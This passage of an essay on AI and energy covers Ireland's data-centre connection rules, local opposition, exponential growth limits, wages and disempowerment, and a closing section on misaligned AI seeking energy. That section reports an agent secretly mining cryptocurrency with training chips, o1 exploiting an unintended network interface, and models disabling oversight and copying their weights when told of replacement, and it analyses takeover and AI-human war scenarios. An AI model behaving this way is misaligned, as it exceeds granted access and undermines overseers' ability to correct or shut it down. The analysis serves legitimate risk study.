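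Households used 28 percent in 2025, so data centres could overtake them within a few years. Data centres accounted for 77 percent of the growth in Irish consumption over the decade, but other customers' consumption still rose by 8 percent. Data centres used up the spare capacity in power stations and in the power lines around Dublin, where developers wanted to build most of them.

EirGrid, which runs Ireland's transmission grid, warned that it might not be able to meet the demand. In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the regulator, told EirGrid to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. EirGrid was to consider whether the site was in a congested area, whether the data centre could generate as much power as it used, and whether it would cut its use on request.

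The CRU said it did not think a moratorium was appropriate. But its conditions amounted to one in practice, according to *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry. EirGrid indicated soon afterwards that it did not expect to connect any more data centres in the Dublin area before 2028.

Even so, data centres used 91 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2021. The halt applied to new connections, so companies that already had one could keep adding computers up to the limit in their contracts. Annual growth slowed from 31 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2025. A government that restricts connections only once its grid is full should expect several more years of growth from the connections it has already approved.

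On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the halt with terms for connecting. New data centres will have to supply power to homes and businesses as well as use it, as The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reported. The main conditions for a large one, with a connection of more than about 10 megawatts, are:

- It must provide new generation or storage, on the site or nearby, that sells into the national electricity market.
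- Within six years of opening, it must match 80 percent of its annual use with additional renewable electricity from within the Republic of Ireland.
- If its power station performs badly, the grid operator can reduce the size of its connection or make its supply less secure.

A data centre that meets the generation requirement does not have to accept routine cuts, though the grid operator can still disconnect it in an emergency. Smaller sites face lighter conditions, and those below about 1 megawatt are exempt. The CRU forbids developers from splitting a large project into small ones to avoid the rules.

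Under these terms, a data centre brings its own capacity, so households don't have to bid against it for power stations, which is the problem PJM has struggled with. Data centres and homes will still compete for fuel, because a power station that can run whenever the grid needs it will often burn gas, much of which Ireland imports. The halt also meant that Ireland gave up investment and tax revenue for four years, and some of the computing probably went to countries whose own grids were filling up.

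The generation rule is also easier for a rich company to meet than for a small one. Technology companies can afford a power station, and many would rather build one than wait years for a grid connection. Rules like Ireland's may therefore limit what data centres cost their neighbours without much reducing the number of data centres.

### How people have resisted

American opponents of data centres complain about noise, water, farmland and air pollution as well as electricity bills, and it is often impossible to tell which complaint decided a case. The opponents have been fairly successful. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, found 20 projects worth $98 billion that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March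 and June 2025. That count is high partly because it includes delayed projects, some of which may still go ahead.

Local governments have the most direct power over data centres, because these usually need planning permission. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents packed its meetings to oppose it. The same month a Virginia judge cancelled the planning approval for one of the world's largest proposed data-centre sites, next to a Civil War battlefield, because the county had not given residents proper notice.

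Other places have stopped accepting applications while they write new rules. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. By July, according to Utility Dive, the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS was warning lenders that taxes, restrictions and moratoriums could make data-centre projects riskier to finance.

Electricity prices have also affected elections. In November 2025, Mikie Sherrill was elected governor of New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates, and Georgia's voters removed two members of the commission that regulates the state's largest utility. Georgia is outside PJM, and its bills had risen largely because of an expensive nuclear plant, but data centres were a prominent issue in both campaigns. The governors of PJM's states had formed a group that September to press for the interests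 of electricity customers.

Violence has been very rare. The most serious known case came in April 2026, when someone fired about a dozen shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Nobody was hurt. Threats against officials are more common than attacks, but the opposition consists mostly of petitions, lawsuits and crowded meetings.

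American electricity bills have risen more gradually than the fuel prices that set off riots in Iran and Kazakhstan, and very few households have lost power because of a data centre. Opponents of data centres also have a good chance of winning by legal means. A few hundred residents at a planning meeting can stop a multibillion-dollar project, which would be much harder to do by sabotage.

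## A fast-growing AI economy: could people be priced out of energy?

Data centres have added about $10 a month to a typical household's electricity costs in PJM's territory, which hurts but leaves most people able to heat their homes. A more serious worry is that AI systems could come to do most of the work in the economy, and their owners could keep buying more energy until ordinary people cannot afford enough. This could happen without anyone taking energy by force. It would depend on how long AI's energy use keeps growing and on what people can still sell once machines can do their jobs.

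### Where steady growth leads

The IEA's projection implies that data centres' electricity use will grow by 14.4 percent a year from 485 TWh in 2025 until 2030. At that rate, it doubles about every five years and grows tenfold every 17. The table shows how long it would take to reach three much larger amounts if growth never slowed, which the IEA does not predict.

| Amount for data centres to match | TWh a year | Years from 2025 |
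|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world uses now | 28,600 | 30 |
| All the energy people use now, including fuel for cars and heating | 176,000 | 44 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.5 billion | 111 |

The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 53,000 times as much energy as the world uses as electricity, but at this rate of growth, energy use would grow from the smaller amount to the larger in only 81 more years.

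Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same arithmetic to other limits. The time to reach a limit is k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use must grow to reach it. Multiplying a resource by a thousand therefore adds only about 7 to k, or 46 years at 15 percent growth. One of their examples is fusion fueled by heavy hydrogen from seawater. The oceans hold enough of it to supply all human energy for about 25 billion years at the current rate of use, but only about 147 years if use grew by 15 percent a year.

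Heat would become a problem before then. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can only get rid of more heat by becoming warmer. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. At 1 percent growth it would take 1,000 years. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, also argue that heat, rather than data or money, will become the main limit on AI in the coming decades if computing keeps growing exponentially.

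The 67-year figure is a poor guide to AI because it applies AI's growth rate to every car, boiler and factory in the world. Data centres use less than a three-hundredth of the energy humans use. If their use alone grew by 15 percent a year, the boiling point would be about 106 years away.

But people would suffer long before the oceans boiled. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) suggests that 3°C of warming from waste heat could cause widespread drought and famine. By the same simple physics, this would take about 5,100 terawatts (TW; 1 TW is 1,000 gigawatts) of extra heat, about 260 times what people produce now. Data centres growing at 15 percent a year would produce that much in about 76 years. Warming would probably reach 3°C sooner, because it also adds water vapour to the air, which traps more heat.

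Waste heat currently has a negligible effect compared with carbon emissions, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). Fossil fuels, nuclear reactors and power beamed down from space all add new heat to the Earth, but solar and wind power add little, since the sunlight behind them would have warmed the Earth anyway.

### Why growth may slow

People have made alarming projections like these before. In 1961 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that in less than 200 years, heat from human energy use would rival the energy arriving from the sun, as *Waste Heat and Habitability* recounts. His projection required energy use to grow by about 5 percent a year. Between 1964 and 2024, it grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year.

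Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. That date looks early even if AI's growth doesn't slow, because AI would not catch up until nearly 2060 if other electricity use keeps growing at its recent 2.9 percent a year. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that AI's growth could slow by itself, for instance if scarce electricity became expensive and made AI less profitable. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) assume that AI's use of electricity, water and other resources will follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off as it meets limits.

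Greater efficiency has not reduced AI's total energy use so far. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If each task in 2025 took a tenth of the energy it had taken a year earlier, AI-focused data centres must have done about 15 times as much work for their electricity use to rise by 50 percent.

*Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) connects this with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. The paradox occurs when demand responds strongly to price, with an elasticity above 1. Demand for AI work seems to be this elastic now, partly because cheaper computing makes heavier uses affordable. That may change if people run out of valuable work to give to AI.

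Equipment shortages could limit growth sooner. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants on site, but to make the supply reliable they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely before 2030, though investment to remove them could allow faster growth afterwards. Even near-term forecasts differ widely. Van de Graaf reports that the highest published estimate of data-centre demand in 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest.

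### Plenty of energy, but who can pay?

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, so the food energy for everyone alive comes to about 0.8 TW. Humanity uses about 20 TW in total. About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity could supply 20 TW from an area roughly the size of France, given average sunshine and no gaps between the panels. Growing food takes much more land, because crops store only a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on them.

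People are therefore not about to run out of energy physically, but they could still go short if demand grew faster than anyone could build power stations. If data centres' electricity use grew by 14.4 percent a year, it would be rising by more than 1,000 TWh annually by about 2045, roughly as much as forecasters expect the entire world to add each year until 2030. In PJM's auctions, supply has already been slow to respond, even to a much higher price.

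People could also go short of essentials because others can pay more for them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) points out that if food stayed scarce while the rest of the economy boomed, people whose incomes were tiny by comparison might not survive. It mentions the role of biofuels in recent famines. When fuel makers buy grain, drivers in rich countries are in effect bidding against families who need it for food, and the drivers can usually pay more.

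### Working alongside better machines

Economists have a standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to sell. Noah Smith explains it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay that he republished with clarifications in 2026. Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 worth of care. Society gets $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the doctor does nothing, but $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient.

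So the doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it. She has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning she gives up less by practising it than the AI would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even if they are worse than others at everything.

The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. A shortage of chips would do this because people do not need chips to live, but a shortage of energy would limit both. If chips became so cheap that energy was the only limit, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Noahpinion doubts that chips will become that cheap. The cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed much less, so something other than energy must be making computing power hard to expand.

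Even where comparative advantage holds and determines which work people should do, it does not guarantee that the work will pay for food and heat. Barnett (2025) raises this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, pointing out that anyone can find a job if they accept a low enough wage.

### What happened to working horses

Engines made horses' ability to pull things nearly worthless. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, observes that all the horses could have stayed employed at some wage, but that wage was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

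The change was even greater in the United States. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to under 3 million in 1960. A mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. At the peak in 1915, horses and mules on and off farms needed 93 million acres of cropland for feed, and by 1960 they needed 5 million. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

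Tractors took decades to replace horses. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor also kept draft animals, since each was better at some tasks. But tractors kept improving while horses did not, and tractors' share of the pulling power on American farms rose from 11 percent in 1920 to 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960.

Tractors made horses uneconomic because the value of the horses' work fell faster than the cost of keeping them. Tractors did not outbid horses for feed, and Olmstead and Rhode think the land no longer needed to grow it almost certainly pushed crop prices down. People could likewise lose their livelihoods to AI while energy stayed cheap, though expensive energy would make their situation worse.

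Horses also differ from people in other ways. They owned no land and could not vote, and their owners decided whether they lived. People do not have to work to survive in the same way, because they can live on savings, pensions and help from others. Some horses were later kept for reasons other than their strength. In 1999 the United States had more than 5 million horses and other equines, almost all for recreation.

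### A wage measured in energy

According to *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), if AI could do every job, a person's wage would settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose that chips have become so cheap that electricity is the main cost of computing, and that a machine can do someone's daily work with 10 kilowatt-hours. Employers would pay that person no more than the price of 10 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the wage is $1 a day. If AI companies bid the price up to $1 per kilowatt-hour, the wage rises to $10 a day, but it still buys only 10 kilowatt-hours.

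If better machines then needed only 1 kilowatt-hour to do the same work, a day's wage would buy less than half of the roughly 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy in a day's food. Most food also costs more than electricity per unit of energy.

Barnett reaches a similar result with a formula that economists often use for total output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. W is land, energy or anything else that investment cannot increase. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can replace people in every kind of work, so building more of it is like adding workers. If labour and capital grow while W stays fixed, each worker has less land or energy to work with and adds less to output. This lowers wages, while better technology raises them.

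The table applies his formula to energy, with invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for energy. Everything starts at 1. Wages and energy prices are relative to the general price of goods.

| Change | Output | Wage | Price of energy | Energy that a wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times as much labour and capital | 63 | 0.63 | 63 | 0.01 |
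| The same, with technology 5 times better | 315 | 3.15 | 315 | 0.01 |
| The same, with 100 times as much energy | 500 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the third row, workers can buy three times as many goods in general as before, but only a hundredth as much energy. Better technology does not help them buy energy, because it raises wages and the price of energy by the same proportion. A larger energy supply does help, and if it grows as fast as the number of human and AI workers, a wage buys as much energy as it did at the start.

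Someone who earns $150 a day can now buy 1,000 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents each. If the energy that a day's income buys fell a hundredfold, they could buy only 10 kilowatt-hours, less than half of the 24 that a home drawing one kilowatt uses in a day. But the formula assumes that energy always takes the same share of income. If businesses could easily replace energy with other inputs, its price would rise less.

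Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level, the minimum needed to stay alive, within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He thinks AI may speed up research enough to keep wages rising for many years, but technology cannot improve forever. Even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

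So far, there is little sign of wages falling toward subsistence. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the data mixed, though payroll records show employment falling among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI makes the economy 32 percent larger by 2030. Pay for cognitive work is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster. That would be painful for office workers, but their pay would still be far above subsistence. However, the number of AI workers could rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones.

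### Gradual disempowerment

Low wages would matter less if people still controlled the economy and the government. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that people would lose this control too, even if no AI system rebelled. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because both depend on them. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If AI replaced workers, households would lose much of their income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what households want.

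Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that makes them more productive. When technology replaces workers, it can end up competing with people for resources. Raising a child takes about as much food and space as it did a century ago, whereas companies can get more computing power from the same energy and silicon every year. At first people would mostly benefit, because they have little other use for silicon and goods would become cheaper. Later, AI's owners would want more of the land and energy that people also need. The human population might then shrink without anyone starving, because fewer couples would feel able to afford children.

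Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs even though the world is rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Entertainment and medicines might still be cheap, since they depend more on thinking than on scarce materials.

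People would presumably object, as some American voters already have over their electricity bills. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters' objections may come to matter less. Governments have had to listen to citizens because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines for its army and police, would need its citizens much less, and the companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying.

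Oil states offer a partial test of this argument, because oil income already makes some rulers less dependent on their people. Several oil-rich monarchies allow little dissent, yet they spend generously on their citizens. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives make a large difference. But even oil states need people to run their ministries and armies, so they cannot show what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

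Timing is another weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled while machines still needed human help, workers would keep some of their bargaining power. A long pause would also give governments time to write rules while they still depended on voters.

### How people could keep their share

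A rich AI economy could supply everyone with a small share of its energy. Suppose it used 2,000 TW, a hundred times what people use now and about 1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth. Reserving 20 TW for people, 1 percent of the total, would let them use as much energy as they do today. Food energy for everyone would take 0.04 percent. The hard part is giving people a claim to this share that they cannot lose.

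One such claim is ownership. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people would probably become much better off even if wages collapsed, because they have other income. Someone who owns part of a power station, for example, gains when electricity becomes expensive. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the economics is sound for anyone with enough investments. Many people have no investments, and those who have them might sell too early, especially if AI companies offered a high price, which would leave their children with nothing.

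Governments could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. To protect people's energy supply, the income would have to rise with the price of energy. An income of $1,000 a month buys about 6,700 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents each. If the price rose a hundredfold but the income stayed the same, it would buy only 67, slightly less than the energy in the food one person eats in a month.

A government could instead set aside land and energy for people and forbid anyone to sell their share. People would then keep their share however high prices rose, but they could not get rich by selling it. Noahpinion's 2026 introduction favours broadly similar laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. The rules for new data centres in Texas and Ireland are a modest start.

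Competition between countries would give governments some reason to weaken these protections, since reserving energy for people would leave less for their AI industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people with AI to lose out to those who do not. For energy, this incentive looks weak as long as the reserved share is around 1 percent of supply. It would be much stronger during a rapid build-up, when AI companies wanted every available power station and people still used most of the supply.

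Noahpinion expects most governments to step in if lives were at stake, by taxing AI's owners or limiting their use of energy. But governments have not always stepped in. The essay mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions. Growing cash crops for distant buyers probably made it worse, and India's British rulers did not have to answer to the people who were starving.

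## An AI system that seeks energy for its own goals: bargain or attack?

Governments can tax the owners of AI companies because the owners are people subject to a country's laws. A misaligned AI system that sought energy for its own goals would be harder to deal with, especially if it had escaped its owner's control. Whether it would use force depends on how badly it needed the energy and whether it could do better by buying or bargaining.

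### Why almost any goal could call for energy

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It couldn't play if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to stop them. It could search more moves with more computers, which would need energy to run. Omohundro concluded that such a robot would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety unless its designers took special care.

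The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, but that certain aims would help it achieve nearly any such goal, including staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Energy is an especially good example of such a resource because every computer and machine needs it.

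Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between states of the world and earns a reward that depends on the state. A state gives the agent power if the agent could earn a lot of reward from there, averaged over many possible goals.

The proof works by counting options. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one it wants most, shutdown is best for one goal in four. Now suppose it could also capture a power station, which would let it choose among 30 more final states. Capturing the station would be best for 30 goals out of 34.

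The assumptions are strong. The agent always acts optimally and knows which state it is in, and the number of states is finite. The options that come with power must include a copy of the options that come without it. Some of the results also require the agent to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, so a goal that a company might actually want counts no more than a bizarre one.

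### From theorems to trained systems

Companies reward particular behaviour during training rather than picking goals at random, and the systems they get are far from optimal. Turner has written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper, because it may mislead people into treating optimal agents as a guide to what training produces. He and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal. The extended result still concerns most settings of a system's parameters, and training does not choose those settings at random.

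In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and still reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. He finds that rational agents with random goals would tend to leave less to chance, keep their goals and prefer choices that leave them more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. A power station might give an agent more choices, but having to fight for it could leave the agent with no choices.

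Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems do not establish the danger people cite them as evidence for. An agent that avoids shutdown in a model has kept some options open, which is far less power than it would need to overcome humanity. It might also have a reason to want energy but a stronger reason not to take it.

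In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thinks it has some truth but may not predict much, because people often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

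This seems right for energy. An AI system with a report to finish by Friday gains nothing from a power station that would take months to capture and repair. One whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use more electricity, but it still has to weigh seizing a station against buying its output.

### AI systems that took more than they were given

The clearest known case of an AI system taking computing power is ROME, an AI agent for software work that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described in a technical report at the end of 2025. During training, security alarms led the researchers to discover that the agent, without being told to, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency.

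The case shows that trial-and-error training can lead an agent to misuse computing power. It is weaker evidence that ROME was gathering resources for a goal, because it is not obvious how mining would have helped with its tasks.

In a 2024 hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model completed its task by using access that nobody had meant to give it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the test in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The program that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer.

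In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein cite other examples. In some experiments, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them, and some tried to disable their oversight and copy what they believed were their own parameters to another server. In a test based on text adventure games, several AI systems sought power.

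These experiments put the systems in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, so they are better evidence of what the systems can do than of how often they would do it. None of the cases involved seizing an energy supply. But an agent that steals computing time by taking over a data centre's chips also takes the electricity that powers them, without needing to capture a power station.

### Would a superintelligence leave Earth its sunlight?

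A much more capable system might build solar panels in space. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that it would then leave Earth alone, because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky disagrees. If the system built a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures all its light, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to give you $77, and that the size of the solar system is likewise no reason to expect the AI to leave Earth its sunlight.

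People could not count on buying the sunlight either. They would have to use it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could make with it, and Yudkowsky would find that surprising. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land.

Yudkowsky adds that people could live on far less sunlight than Earth receives, since their bodies need only 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of it. An AI system that cared about people could easily spare enough energy to keep them alive, even in a much smaller solar system. The size of the solar system would make no difference if the AI did not care about them.

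The argument assumes that the system can always use more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building such systems. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that persistent systems solve harder problems and sell better, and that an unambitious system might still build an ambitious successor to do its work. His example of persistence is o1, but o1's task ended once it had the answer, so its effort is weak evidence that a system would keep seeking more energy without limit.

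The comparison with Arnault also describes a very late stage. Before an AI system had built much in space, it would have to get its energy on Earth. Taking over humanity's supply would give it several hundred times what data centres use now. At this earlier stage, people's share would be most of what was available, so the AI would have a much stronger reason to take it than in Yudkowsky's example.

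### A little concern, or a little caution

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the AI not caring about people at all. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that even very slight concern could be enough for it to keep them alive. He estimates that doing so would probably delay an AI system's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that it would lose less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control.

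He guesses that there is an 85 percent chance that a misaligned system that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to spare people. The motive could come from its training or from trade, for instance with aliens who cared about humans and would offer something in return for their survival. But he thinks a slight motive would not be enough in about a fifth of those cases. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, it might fall behind rival AI systems if it spared people, or it might never act on something it barely cared about. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives his estimate of roughly 70 percent that a slight motive exists and is sufficient.

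Even if people survived, their lives might be grim. Greenblatt points out that an AI system with only a slight motive to keep people alive could let its industry boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. A slight motive also wouldn't stop the system from killing people during the takeover, when doing so might improve its chance of winning. Overall, he expects a takeover to kill about half of everyone alive and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

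One reader of the notes put the chance that the AI system would have even slight concern for people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argued that if developers knew how to give an AI system a lasting concern for people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a serious objection, but training can partly succeed. Many people care somewhat about animals but care more about cheap meat, and an AI system might similarly have some concern for people while caring more about something else.

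A more speculative reply is that the AI might spare people out of caution. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes that if humans succeed in building an AI that shares their goals, they should later run many simulations of worlds on the verge of advanced AI. Whenever a simulated AI took over but left people unharmed, humans would reward it with ten real planets. An AI that took over our world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it would give up one planet if its world was real and gain ten if its world was simulated. If its only goal was to get as many planets as possible, it should spare Earth whenever it thought the chance that it was in such a simulation was above one in eleven.

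Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, objects that humanity's chance of success may be so small that almost no such simulations would exist, and that a successful civilisation might prefer to use its planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that only a few people would need to provide the resources, and promises to be one of them. The plan also requires the AI to bind itself to sparing people before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. Relying on the plan would be reckless, but it requires almost nothing of us now, and an AI system that was unsure whether it was in a simulation might consider it.

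### A war between equals

These replies concern an AI system that has already won. Goldstein studies an earlier stage, when AI systems with conflicting goals are about as powerful as humanity. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a war.

The bargaining model still gives a result in that case. If an AI had a 99.9 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 0.1 percent of the prize, people could expect 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the prize from a bargain. If the prize were all the Sun's light, even 0.1 percent would be about two million times what Earth receives. So in theory, a tiny chance of defeating the AI would be enough to bargain for Earth's sunlight. But nothing would make the AI keep the deal once that chance was gone.

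AI systems would not need a state to fight a war against humans of nearly equal power. They could coordinate through online polls and digital money, or fight as rebels inside existing countries. Being inside a country would make its energy easier to seize. A foreign army has to invade an oil field before it can use it, but an AI system that ran an electricity grid's control rooms would already be in place.

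Goldstein gives seven reasons why the two sides would find it hard to judge each other's strength:

- Nobody can convert a score on an AI capability test into a chance of winning a war.
- The fighting might be mostly digital, for instance over control of large parts of the internet, and there is little experience of wars like that.
- The two sides have different weaknesses. Germs that kill people do nothing to computer chips.
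- Humans and AI systems have never fought before, so there are no past results to learn from.
- Engineers have little insight into how an AI system will pursue its goals, because it developed its strategies during training.
- A system that behaved predictably in tests may do something surprising in a new situation.
- AI systems make decisions far faster than people, and it is hard to predict how much this would help them.

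Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war. They may analyse evidence differently, both have reasons to bluff, and many people may never accept that an AI system could be more than a docile servant. Uncertainty alone does not lead to war, since two equally uncertain parties might agree that the odds are even, but disagreement can rule out a bargain. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, people who were certain of winning would demand four-fifths of it, which leaves too little for an AI that thought the odds were even.

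He does not consider that people can run thousands of experiments on copies of an AI system, an advantage that no general has had over an enemy army. But the experiments would mislead people if the system recognised that it was being tested and hid its abilities.

Goldstein also says that AI systems may attach little value to physical resources or territory. If so, energy would be an unlikely reason for war. But he argues that AI goals would conflict with human ones partly because almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources. The two claims are compatible if a system has no interest in land for its own sake but still needs electricity and somewhere to put its computers. It would then care far more about a few power stations and data centres than about other territory.

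### Growing power and missing limits

Humanity would be the declining side, as Japan's leaders believed their country was in 1941, and might attack while it still had a good chance of winning. The AI systems could foresee this and attack first. Goldstein expects the power shift to be unusually fast because more data and computing power make AI systems steadily better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can increasingly help to improve AI.

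A sudden improvement on a test doesn't necessarily bring a sudden improvement in the odds of winning a war, though, because a cleverer system still needs chips, machines and electricity to defeat an army, and power stations take years to build. This delay might be one of the few ways scarce energy makes war less likely, since gradual shifts in power leave more time for bargaining. A system that could win mainly by hacking or persuasion would face less of a delay.

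Some deals would change the balance of power between people and AI systems. Goldstein gives the examples of letting AI systems improve themselves and letting people switch them off. He sees no obvious compromise because each deal would make one side stronger in every later dispute. Supplying an AI system with electricity raises both problems, because whoever controls the supply can switch the system off, and the system could use any spare electricity to improve itself. As with oil, selling the system electricity in small amounts would be safer than giving it control of the source.

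If war did break out, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side that thinks its opponent will hold back with probability x can expect 0.4x from holding back and 0.1 + 0.2x from total war. Holding back is the better choice only if x is above one half.

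Human enemies can reach that level of trust because they recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline, a ban on nuclear weapons or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose, as when each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AI systems might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other humans.

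Goldstein probably overstates the lack of symmetry. An AI system that depends on data centres and power stations has physical things to lose, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings showed. Both sides would need the electricity grid, so they might agree to spare it. But the agreement would break down if the AI had its own power supply, or if people decided that cutting off their own electricity was the only way to stop the AI.

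### The case for giving AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein think the law makes such a war more likely because it treats AI systems as property. Owners may delete or retrain a system at any time and can expect the state's help if it resists. A misaligned system has little to gain by waiting for that to happen. Threatening it with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

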